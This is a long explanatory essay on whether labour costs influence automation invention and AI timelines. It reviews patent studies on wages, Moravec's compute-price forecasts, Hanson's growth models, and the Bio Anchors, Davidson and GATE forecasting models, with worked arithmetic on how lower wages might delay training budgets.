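Over a longer period the effect can build up, because inventors learn from one another's work. Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent, worldwide 10 per cent fall in high-skilled wages relative to low-skilled wages. In the simulation, automation's share of machinery patents between 1997 and 2011 rose by 4.3 percentage points on average, and more than half of that rise came from knowledge spreading between firms. Adoption of a machine does not build on itself in this way, because it stops once every firm has the machine. The simulation ignores the effect that more automation would have on wages, so it is not a forecast.

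### Minimum wages and Germany's Hartz reforms

Wages can change for many reasons, some of which might also affect inventors directly. Hémous and colleagues therefore looked at wage changes caused by government policy. In one test, they used minimum wages from 22 countries in place of low-skilled wages. The elasticities ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 across versions of the test, but not all were statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect, since many factory workers earn more than the minimum.

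The other test used the Hartz reforms, which Germany introduced between 2003 and 2005 to reduce unemployment. The government deregulated temporary work, cut long-term unemployment benefits and lowered social contributions on low-paid jobs. Low-skilled labour costs stopped growing while high-skilled labour costs kept rising. If wages drive invention, firms that sold machines to German factories should have become less interested in automation.

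Hémous and colleagues followed 2,156 foreign firms, excluding German ones because the reforms could have affected them in other ways. Automation patents grew somewhat faster at firms with more exposure to Germany between 2000 and 2005, but the trend reversed after 2005. A firm with a German weight of 0.1, close to the average, had a 27 per cent smaller increase in automation patents between 2005 and 2010 than a firm with no exposure. Other machinery patents did not show the same reversal. The gap began to close after 2010, either because the effect of the reforms was temporary or because of the recession that followed the financial crisis.

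The effect of the German reforms on automation patents is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size is hard to reconcile with the main results. Between 2003 and 2008, German low-skilled wages fell by 12.3 per cent relative to high-skilled wages, compared with the rest of the world. Using an elasticity of 2.5, Hémous and colleagues calculate that this should reduce automation patents by about 31 per cent, which they consider consistent with the 27 per cent they observed. But that calculation applies to a firm that sells only in Germany. For a firm with a German weight of 0.1, average relative wages would change by only about a tenth as much, so the predicted reduction is about 3 per cent, roughly a ninth of the observed effect. The reforms may also have lowered employers' costs in ways that don't show up in wage data, for example by making it easier to fill vacancies. Even so, they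 are better evidence that cheaper labour discourages automation inventions than of how large the effect is.

### Cheap labour in China and American inventions

A firm can also reduce its labour costs by moving production to another country. Bena and Simintzi (2025), in *Machines could not compete with Chinese labor*, studied how this affected invention at American companies. Chinese factory wages were about $0.25 an hour around 2000, roughly a fiftieth of what American manufacturers paid. But American firms could not keep all of the savings, because China often required them to work with local partners and suppliers, who took part of the profit. In November 1999 the United States and China signed an agreement under which China removed many of these restrictions. The negotiations had nearly collapsed several times, so firms could not easily have planned for the agreement.

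Bena and Simintzi used patent claims to measure process innovation, meaning new ways of producing something rather than new products. The claims in an American patent define what it protects, and the opening words of each claim usually show whether it covers a process or a product. A Ford patent for "a method of manufacturing a vehicle" contains process claims, while an Apple patent for a display that can also sense images contains product claims.

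In their 2022 draft, Bena and Simintzi compared firms that already had a subsidiary in China before 1999 with firms that had subsidiaries in other low-wage countries. The sample covered about 213,000 patents from 1995 to 2004. After the agreement, the share of process claims at the firms with Chinese subsidiaries fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to the others, or 12 per cent of the median share. It fell by 3 points, or 10 per cent, relative to all American multinationals that had no operations in China, in a sample of about 348,000 patents. The effect was stronger for firms whose Chinese wage bill was large relative to their total production costs, which suggests that cheap labour was the reason.

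Process innovation is only a rough measure of automation. Hémous and colleagues point out that some new processes save materials rather than labour, and that many automation inventions are products. A new industrial robot, for example, is a product for the company that makes it. Bena and Simintzi also measured a share, so their result is more about the direction of invention than its pace. Still, their result shows that an inventor's location may matter less than where the technology would be used. American firms put less of their inventive effort into production methods once they had better access to cheap labour elsewhere, even though wages in the United States had not fallen.

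### Evidence from other changes in labour supply

Hémous and colleagues also describe a study by Alexander Danzer, Carsten Feuerbaum and Fabian Gaessler (2020), which used a German policy on where immigrants settled. It found that an increase in the local supply of labour reduced automation inventions in the area. A local effect is a little surprising if inventors sell to the whole world, and it may mean that some of them design machines for their own factories or for nearby customers.

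Shmuel San (2023) found that after the bracero programme ended, innovation increased more for labour-intensive crops than for other crops. The end of the programme thus changed what people invented, as well as leading farms to adopt labour-saving methods, as Clemens and colleagues found. Unlike the counties flooded in 1927, the farms that lost their braceros may have been a large enough market to interest inventors.

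David Andersson, Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz (2022) found more innovation in the parts of 19th-century Sweden that lost more people to emigration to the United States. They did not separate automation from other inventions, so emigration might have encouraged innovation for reasons other than the cost of labour.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found that countries with faster-ageing populations adopted more robots and produced more patents in robotics and numerically controlled machines. Hémous and colleagues combined these results with separate estimates of how ageing affects the pay of American factory workers. This gave rough elasticities with respect to relative blue-collar wages of 3.9 for robot adoption and 1.5 for inventions. If these figures are roughly right, invention responds to wages, but less strongly than adoption does. The comparison of countries is weaker evidence than the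 comparison of firms, because ageing countries can differ from others in many ways that affect their robot industries.

### How far the results apply to AI

Hémous and colleagues studied patents for machinery, a category that includes machine tools, robots, and textile and paper machines and makes up about 18 per cent of all patents. These machines mostly replace low-skilled workers, whereas AI can also replace skilled ones. None of these studies measures whether higher pay for skilled workers encourages the invention of technology that replaces them. The University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, reports that the researchers have called for further work on how high-skilled wages influence newer technologies such as AI.

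Computers are in some ways a closer precedent than factory machinery. In his review, Lewis describes a study he and Mark Doms did of American cities in the 1990s, which found that firms adopted more computers per worker where immigration raised the share of workers with a college education. Lewis notes that this does not prove that computers and graduates are especially complementary, because standard theory also predicts more equipment per worker when the workforce is more skilled. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a shortage of office workers would speed up the use of every kind of software.

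Even if AI responded to low-skilled wages as strongly as machinery does, a wage change in one country would have little effect on a developer with customers worldwide. If a country accounts for 5 per cent of the developer's market, a 10 per cent rise in low-skilled wages there would raise the average low-skilled wage the developer's customers pay by about 0.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 2.7, that would increase inventions by about 1.4 per cent.

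A worldwide change in wages would matter more, but these studies are not designed to measure it. They compare firms or places in the same years, so they don't show the effect of anything that affects all of them equally. One firm may also respond to higher wages by hiring researchers away from another, which would look like an effect on invention even if total research stayed the same.

Patent counts are also a poor guide to when a particular breakthrough will happen. If a milestone requires 1,000 small improvements and inventors make 50 a year, it will take 20 years. If higher wages raised that rate by 30 per cent, it would take a little over 15. Factory robots may progress in this way, through many small improvements to grippers, sensors and control software. But if the milestone also depends on an idea nobody has had yet, or on computing power that is still too expensive, 30 per cent more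 patents could leave the date almost unchanged.

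## Early forecasts that compared the price of computers with the price of workers, 1976 to 2017

In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec began making the first forecasts that used prices to predict when human-level AI would arrive. He treated the cost of computing as the main obstacle. He estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, worked out what that much power cost, and projected when the price would fall to a level someone would pay.

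In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the human visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one. After allowing for shortcuts, he judged the visual system equal to about 100,000 PDP-10s. He separately estimated from the number of neurons that the whole brain was equal to about a million. A machine almost as powerful as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 if bought in bulk, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that by 1986 $1 million would buy as much computing power as a brain has.

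Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, doubted that computing power was the main problem. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not be adequate even with a billion times more power. He thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, but he conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase in power.

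In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) calculated that 10,000 of the fastest scientific computers could match a brain, but would cost $100 billion. If past trends continued, the price would fall to $10 million in twenty years. Purpose-built circuits could cut it much further, and he expected human-equivalent machines "costing a year's salary" within that time. He also expected demand for robots to grow as human labour became more expensive.

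### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's later paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), bases its estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because biologists understood it well and programmers had written software that did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which implies that matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

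He checked this figure against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about 3 trillion instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction.

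The table shows how his forecasts changed. The 1988 figures come from his book *Mind Children*.

| Forecast | Instructions per second to match a brain | Price of the computer | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1 trillion | $1 million | 1986 |
| 1978 | 1 trillion | A year's salary | About 1998 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2020s |

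The 1976 forecast was far too optimistic about prices. In the mid-1980s a typical research workstation cost about $10,000 and ran a million instructions a second. At that price, a trillion instructions a second would have cost around $10 billion, rather than the forecast $1 million. The later forecasts were much more accurate. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, reports that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. That met the first of his 1988 forecasts several years early. The 1998 forecast also looks roughly right. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, can do about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The comparison is loose, because a graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose computers Moravec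 had in mind.

These forecasts covered only hardware, and McCarthy was right that hardware was not enough. In 2004 the Virginia Tech machine had the power that Moravec had once thought sufficient, but nobody knew how to program it to do what a person can do. Moravec later allowed more time for programming, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots running 100 trillion instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after the hardware became cheap.

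### Why $1,000?

In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He expected human-level machines much later, because he did not think anyone would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Such computers were more valuable for physical simulations, which people could not do. Machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the computer.

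That is much stricter than the break-even price. Suppose a computer lasts three years and replaces someone who works 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour. If we ignore the cost of power, software and a robot body, the computer would save money at any price below $120,000. Moravec thought that computer performance was doubling every year in the late 1990s. At that rate, the price would fall from $120,000 to $1,000 in about seven years. If the worker cost only $2 an hour, the break-even price would be $12,000, which the computer would reach a little over three years later. Even a tenfold difference in wages changes the date in such a forecast by only a few years, because computing gets cheaper so quickly.

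The comparison between one supercomputer and one worker also leaves out copying, which Moravec described in the same article. He expected manufacturers to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, and then copy the results into every robot. If a $20 million computer can train a program that replaces 10,000 workers, it costs $2,000 per worker, so the low wage of any one worker is a poor reason not to use it. The cost of each robot's own computer still matters, since every robot needs one.

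The difference between building the first human-level AI and using it widely came up again in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange between Moravec and several reviewers. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if progress depended on researchers' computers, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a researcher and a standard computer each cost $100,000 a year, AI needs a computer a million times as powerful as the standard one, and the cost of computing halves every year.

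| Researchers | Yearly computing cost for each | Year in which AI becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

Ten researchers with supercomputers could have human-level AI in year 14, if they made every necessary discovery. But the AI would cost $10 million a year to run, and would take almost seven more years to become as cheap as a $100,000 researcher. Concentrating the money on these ten researchers would bring the first AI forward by six years without changing when AI becomes cheaper than people. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, but he suggested that "maybe Microsoft" or another company would greatly increase its researchers' computing power.

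Hanson also objected that many fields of AI might be limited by knowledge rather than computing power. Another reviewer, Anders Sandberg, roughly estimated the brain's power at 100 times Moravec's figure. If costs halved every year, his higher estimate would delay the hardware by less than seven years, so an error in the brain estimate matters less than the possibility that hardware is not the limit.

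### Hanson's growth model

In September 1998 Hanson circulated a first version of a model of what would happen to wages once machines could replace people. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) treats machines as both a complement to workers and a substitute for them. He compared this with transport, where carriages made horses more useful until cars replaced them. In the simplest version,

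output = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

where *A* is general technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers, meaning computers intelligent enough to do any human job. Ordinary computers make labour more productive, while machine workers compete with people directly.

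An investor will build a machine worker only if it earns at least the yearly cost of owning it, which is

price of the computer × (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall)

Suppose a computer able to do a person's work costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 per cent a year. Owning the machine then costs about $40,000 a year, of which $35,000 is lost value and $5,000 is interest. If the person's wage is $30,000 a year, nobody builds one. Fast progress gives investors a reason to wait, because the same machine will soon be cheaper.

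While machine workers cost more than human workers, wages rise as output grows. Once the yearly cost of owning a machine worker falls to the human wage, investors build as many as they can profitably employ. Competition then keeps the wage equal to that yearly cost, so the wage halves every two years along with computer prices and can fall below what a person needs to live on. People could still become richer if they owned enough of the machines and other capital.

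Hanson then calculated how fast the economy would grow. He set the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, and assumed that the population would grow by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1 per cent.

| | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers, with some jobs reserved for people | About 31% | 27 months |
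| Machine workers in every job | 45% | 18 months |

Growth speeds up because slow human population growth no longer limits the economy. Factories can make machine workers as fast as employers want them, and each costs less than the last. In the middle row, customers insist on human service for some jobs, which keep a weight of 0.05. Human wages then rise with the economy.

In the version of Hanson's model where technology also improves with experience, a small amount of automation can have a large effect. Reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth keeps accelerating and never reaches a steady rate. Hanson used the simpler version for his main results because he wanted conservative estimates.

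He also relaxed the assumption that computers become able to do every job at once. In a task model, people have a larger advantage in some jobs than in others, and computers take over one job after another. In his example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in four years. Wages would fall by about a quarter in that time, even though output per person would more than double.

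In both versions, wages determine when firms use machine workers but not how fast computers improve, because Hanson took the rate of improvement as given. If the wage in the $40,000 example were $20,000, investors would wait two more years for the price to fall. The model therefore shows that lower wages delay adoption, but it does not show whether they affect innovation in automation.

Hanson mentioned one date, from his separate study of growth over human history. Its median projection was that the world economy would begin doubling every one to two years around 2025, although he stressed the large uncertainty. Instead, the world economy still grows by about 3 per cent a year, and at that rate it takes more than twenty years to double. The model itself does not depend on this date and has not really been tested, since machines cannot yet do every job at a competitive price.

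### Could cheap labour hold AI back?

In Hanson's model, wages stay high until machines can replace almost everyone. In *How Low-Paying Jobs and Weak Safety Nets Reduce Innovation and Productivity* (2017), the journalist Ryan Avent tried to explain why wages and productivity were growing so slowly despite impressive new technology. He thought that digital technology had already made labour cheap, and that cheap labour was slowing further automation.

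In his account, most displaced workers cannot afford to stop working, so they compete for other jobs and push down pay. Digital technology also lets firms move work abroad or reorganise it so that they need fewer people. As wages fall, it becomes profitable to employ people in jobs that produce very little, such as a fifth gardener for a rich household. Firms then have less reason to automate. They also miss the small improvements that come from using a new technology, so the technology develops more slowly. *The Race between Man and Machine* includes a similar feedback in its formal model, where automation lowers the cost of labour and so discourages further automation.

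Avent argued that the falling price of computers does not cancel this effect, because computers are not the main expense. A firm also has to work out how to reorganise production around them. Suppose a warehouse could replace 50,000 hours of labour a year with a system that costs $100,000 a year for computing and $900,000 a year for redesign and management. The break-even wage is $20 an hour. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, that wage falls only to $18.20, so a warehouse that pays $17 an hour would still keep its workers.

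This account of slow adoption is plausible, and the evidence from factories and farms supports the link between wages and adoption. But Avent's main evidence, the combination of weak pay and weak productivity growth, fits other explanations equally well. The economist Robert Gordon, whom Avent mentions, argued that there was too little important new technology, which would slow productivity growth and, in turn, wage growth. Labour also did not keep getting cheaper after 2017, as pay for low-wage American workers rose quickly during the labour shortages that followed the pandemic. Avent was writing about automation in general and did not predict a delay to human-level AI.

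The economist Eli Dourado applied a similar idea to human-level AI, or strong AI, in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*. He was responding to Hanson, who expected the first strong AI to be an emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain. Dourado argued that narrower programs, or weak AI, would do much of the same work without the drawbacks of a human mind. For example, people got websites that list flights instead of the artificial travel agent they once expected, and most customers prefer the websites because they don't have to make conversation. Emulations would also dislike constant monitoring, and their owners might feel obliged to treat them well. Dourado thought this burden might be worth bearing if labour were expensive, but he expected weak AI to have already made labour cheap.

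Weak AI can reduce what an inventor of strong AI could earn in two ways. First, it can do the same task for less money. Suppose a human travel agent costs $20 per booking and a website costs $1. The inventor could earn up to $20 per booking before the website, but at most $1 afterwards, whatever happens to wages. Second, weak AI can lower wages for other work. If former travel agents look for office jobs and push the wage there down from $20 an hour to $17, strong AI that does the office work saves $3 an hour less. The first effect could be large for any task that weak AI does well, but only the fall in wages matters for tasks that weak AI cannot do.

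### Software in an economy of emulated workers

Hanson's own scenario, in *The Age of Em* (2016), is an economy run by emulations, or "ems". Once a few hundred or thousand good workers have been scanned, anyone with spare hardware can copy them. Competition brings most wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level abilities at that point, so em labour would be in high demand for a substantial period.

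Hanson expected other kinds of AI to develop slowly because of their past rate of progress, not because em labour would be cheap. io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* reports that he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human abilities. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries. Hanson did think that low em wages would push programmers to write faster software rather than software that is easier to design, but he did not argue that this would slow AI down.

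Cheap ems might even speed it up. The programmers would be ems too, so low wages would reduce both the cost of research and the savings from automation. A project that takes a million hours of em labour and saves ten million hours is worthwhile whether ems earn $30 an hour or 30 cents. Ems would also work faster than people. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson put their typical speed at 1,000 times that of a person. At that speed, four centuries of programming would take less than five months, although experiments that depend on hardware or the physical world would take longer.

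Hanson's informal survey has been a poor guide to AI. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2042. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised his estimate of the chance that his scenario would be a useful guide from at least 5 per cent to 80 per cent.

### What happened after 2017

Cheap labour can delay human-level AI only if it reduces what developers expect to earn. A fall in the average wage may not do that. Suppose 80 workers cost $20 an hour and 20 specialists cost $80, for an average of $32. If displaced workers push the lower wage down to $15, the average falls to $28, but replacing a specialist could still save up to $80 an hour. Companies that build AI to write software are in roughly this situation, since programmers are well paid. Weak AI can also raise wages in the work it leaves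 to people, as ordinary computers do in Hanson's model.

The argument also assumes that weak AI does not make strong AI cheaper to develop. Suppose strong AI would save its customers $1 billion and cost $950 million to develop. If weak AI reduced wages enough to cut those savings by 10 per cent, the project would lose $50 million. But if weak AI also halved the development cost, the project would gain $425 million. Moravec had expected something like this in 1976, when he wrote that inefficient early systems would contribute to their own improvement.

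AI has since developed much as he expected in this respect. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017. From 2020 it became clear that a single model trained to predict text could translate, answer questions and write programs. Developers no longer had to choose between building a narrow product and working towards a general one, because they could sell the same model for both purposes. Dourado had treated a travel website and an artificial travel agent as rivals, but the same technology could now be used for both. Income from early models helped to pay for larger ones, and programmers used the models to write code for their successors.

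Developers also trained general-purpose models without waiting for a $1,000 computer to match the brain. They used supercomputers that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, because they could then sell copies of the models to millions of customers. Microsoft helped pay for the supercomputers, as Moravec had suggested it might, but it built them for OpenAI's researchers.

These years provide strong evidence against the idea that useful weak AI removes the demand for more general AI. They provide weaker evidence about the effect of cheap labour, because wages did not collapse. If AI had pushed down pay for programmers and other professionals before it could replace them, investors might have expected less revenue and spent less on training. Since 2020, forecasters have had to estimate training spending directly, along with the price of computing.

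## Forecasts built on computing power and the money spent on it, 2020 to 2026

The main forecasts of this kind estimate how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system and when a developer would be able and willing to pay for it. Wages can affect that date because much of the potential revenue from AI is money that employers now spend on labour, but most of the forecasts do not include wages directly.

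### Cotra's training budget

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became known as Bio Anchors. She wanted to predict when AI would become transformative, meaning that its impact would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She discussed transformative AI in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

Cotra first estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, mostly by comparison with the human brain. She then looked for the year in which

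computing needed with 2020 algorithms ÷ improvement in algorithms = computing per dollar × dollars spent on one training run

She expected the computing needed to halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. The remaining factor was how much money someone would spend.

The most expensive published training run had cost about $1 million, and Cotra guessed that unpublished ones had cost up to $8 million. She expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion by 2025. The largest technology firms each had around $100 billion in cash and could borrow several times as much, so she thought a single run might cost a few hundred billion dollars by 2040. This implied that spending would double about every two years after 2025.

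Cotra also set a ceiling on spending for the final training run. She inferred from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme that a government could spend about 0.75 per cent of GDP a year on one project for four years. She raised this to 1 per cent for five years, or 5 per cent of a year's GDP in total, because transformative AI would be worth more. She assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as the final training run, so the ceiling for the run was 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. For the United States in 2020, that was about $210 billion.

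Cotra did not use wages in any of these steps, and they would probably make little difference at the ceiling. Employers worldwide pay workers roughly $50 trillion a year. A developer that could earn 2 per cent of that would receive $1 trillion a year. If all wages halved, it would receive $500 billion, still more than twice the ceiling.

In discussion of the draft, Cotra suggested another way to set the budget. A forecaster could estimate the total gain from a transformative model and the developer's share of it, then work out what a rational firm would invest. Wages would matter much more in this calculation. But she thought firms would probably spend less than that, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it and companies can raise only so much capital.

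If wages did affect the budget, the delay in Cotra's model would be fairly short. Halving the budget would postpone the date by about nine months while spending was still doubling every two years. Once spending reached the ceiling and grew only with GDP, the delay would be about fourteen months, since cheaper computing and better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

Other forecasters disagreed with Cotra about spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with the answers that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. Cotra was closer, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

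### Davidson's gap and the investors' response

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on its own development until someone trains the transformative model. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added two kinds of feedback, in which useful AI attracts more investment and does some of the research. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely, as well as the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber deciding which pipe to replace.

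Davidson measured the distance between 20 per cent automation and full automation in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. His best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute for training, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He based this partly on language models. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much computing power in training as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would mean a factor of 90,000. Comparisons of human brain sizes suggested a factor of only 10 to 100.

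Davidson's simple calculation, which assumes no help from AI, gives about eight years to cover the 10,000-fold gap. His full model with best-guess inputs gives about twelve years without AI's help and five with it. When he varied all the inputs at random, the median was about three years.

In Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and working methods, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. The same AI could therefore meet this definition where labour costs more than the break-even wage but not where it costs less.

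Davidson did not compare the cost of AI with wages for each task. His model implies that AI will do tasks much more cheaply than people, so the comparison would rarely change the result. With his best-guess inputs, there would be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion human-level systems by the time someone trained the first one.

Davidson weighted each task by its economic value in 2020, so wages also affect how much each task counts. Suppose an economy has one million office workers who earn $50 an hour and nine million who earn $5. The first group is a tenth of the workforce but receives 53 per cent of the pay. AI that could do only that group's work would therefore count as having automated more than half the economy.

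Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential when it could readily automate 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, though one of his footnotes gives 3 per cent. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run would triple each year until it reached a limit, and the money and effort going into chip research would grow by 17 per cent a year instead of about 4 per cent. He chose these rates by judgement, based partly on how fast wartime munitions production and American defence and space research after the Second World War had grown. He acknowledged that he had not modelled anyone's incentive to invest.

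This threshold is a share of tasks, so it stays at 6 per cent whatever wages are. By Davidson's rough method of valuing automation, 6 per cent of the world's work is worth about $3 trillion a year. If investors responded to that sum rather than to the share of tasks, halving all wages would raise the threshold to 12 per cent. Once 20 per cent of tasks are automated, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about another 20 per cent of tasks on average. If the same were true at lower levels, reaching a threshold of 12 per cent instead of 6 would take about twice as much effective compute.

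Investors spent heavily on AI when its revenue was still a small fraction of $3 trillion a year, presumably because of what they expected it to do later. For such investors, the relevant wage is what employers will be paying when the AI is ready, not what they pay today.

Davidson also tested his assumptions and found that the speed of the transition depended most on the computing needed for full automation, the size of the gap and the returns to research. The growth of investment was not among the seven assumptions he listed. With the same training requirements as Cotra, his model gave a median date of 2043, about ten years earlier than hers.

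Both forecasts now look too late because they underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes John Crox's 2025 comparison of their assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computing, but they had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. Over ten years, these rates compound to 14-fold and 59,000-fold improvements. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast moved to 2030. An error in the effect of wages on budgets would have to be enormous to change the forecasts as much.

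### GATE's planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces Davidson's assumptions about investment with a planner, an imaginary decision-maker that economists use to work out the best use of an economy's resources. The planner divides output between consumption and investment in AI chips, research on better chips, research on better algorithms, and ordinary buildings and machines. It chooses the allocation that gives households the most valuable consumption over time, with less weight on consumption in the distant future.

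The effective compute used in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do:

share of tasks = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × log(*C*/*C*₀) / log(*T*/*C*₀)

Here *C* is the effective compute of the largest run, *C*₀ is the level at which AI starts to automate additional tasks, *T* is the level needed to automate all of them and *f*₀ is the share of tasks that AI can already do. Suppose *f*₀ is 5 per cent and *T* is 10,000 times *C*₀. A training run 100 times as large as *C*₀ is halfway from *C*₀ to *T* on a logarithmic scale, so AI can do 52.5 per cent of tasks. Each further tenfold increase adds about 24 percentage points.

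Cheap labour cannot change what a given model can do, since the formula contains no wage. But it can affect where the planner uses the model, because the planner uses AI only where the benefits exceed the costs. Suppose an extra hour of human work adds $20 of output, and the computing needed to do the same work would add $12 if used elsewhere. The planner gives the task to AI and moves the worker to something else. If the hour of human work added only $8, the planner would leave the task to the person.

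The $20 is in effect a wage, but the model calculates it and the user cannot set it. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* cannot model wages or prices. A user who wanted to study cheap labour could add more workers, so that each extra worker added less output. But this would also raise total output, giving the planner more to invest. As in Acemoglu's theory, the effect on technology could go either way.

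Costly labour can bring automation forward in GATE because a developer can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more computing each time the model runs, for example by having it produce many answers and choose the best. In one version of the formula, a task that needs ten times the training compute of the largest run so far costs 100 times as much to run as it eventually will.

Suppose the eventual cost is $1 for the amount of work a person does in an hour, and the largest training run grows tenfold each year.

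| Time | Largest run, as a share of what the task needs | Cost of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | $100 |
| After six months | 32% | $10 |
| After one year | 100% | $1 |

Employers who pay $50 an hour would start using AI for this task after about two months, and those who pay $5 would start after about eight. A tenfold difference in wages therefore shifts adoption by about six months, or less if computing also becomes cheaper in the meantime. Extra computing can substitute for training only up to a limit, so a task far beyond the model's abilities can't be automated, however high the wage.

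In *GATE*, the order in which AI automates tasks depends only on their difficulty. Incentives can affect how soon AI automates a task but not that order, so high wages for programmers cannot lead a developer to work on programming first. The model leaves out the kind of response to one group's wages that Hémous and colleagues found in machinery patents.

GATE's planner also counts all the benefits of research, whereas a company counts only what it can earn. Users can correct for this with a setting that makes the planner undervalue research. Another setting makes the planner uncertain whether AI will ever be able to do every task, which generally leads it to invest more cautiously.

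### If wages were half as high

None of these models directly shows how much a fall in wages would delay a training run, but a simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose the budget for the largest training run is $1 billion this year and triples each year, and that developers always spend in proportion to the wages AI could replace. If those wages were half as high, the budget would be $500 million this year and $1.5 billion next year. Developers would still be able to afford any given run, but about eight months later. In general,

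delay in years = *ε* × ln(old wage ÷ new wage) ÷ ln(growth factor of the budget)

where *ε* is the elasticity of the budget with respect to wages. With an *ε* of 1 and a growth factor of 3, halving wages gives ln 2 ÷ ln 3, which is 0.63 years or 7.6 months.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gives a growth rate for training costs of about threefold a year from 2009 to July 2022. Costs cannot keep growing at that rate indefinitely, because a $1 billion training budget that tripled every year would exceed the world's annual output in less than eleven years.

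The eight months is the delay until developers can afford a run at a given dollar cost. The delay in reaching a given level of ability is probably shorter, because chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. According to Epoch AI figures that Alexander reports, the computing used in the largest runs grows about 3.6-fold a year and effective compute about 10.7-fold.

| Target | Growth per year | Delay if the budget halves |
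|---|---|---|
| A training run of a given cost | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| A given amount of computing | 3.6-fold | 6.5 months |
| A given amount of effective compute | 10.7-fold | 3.5 months |

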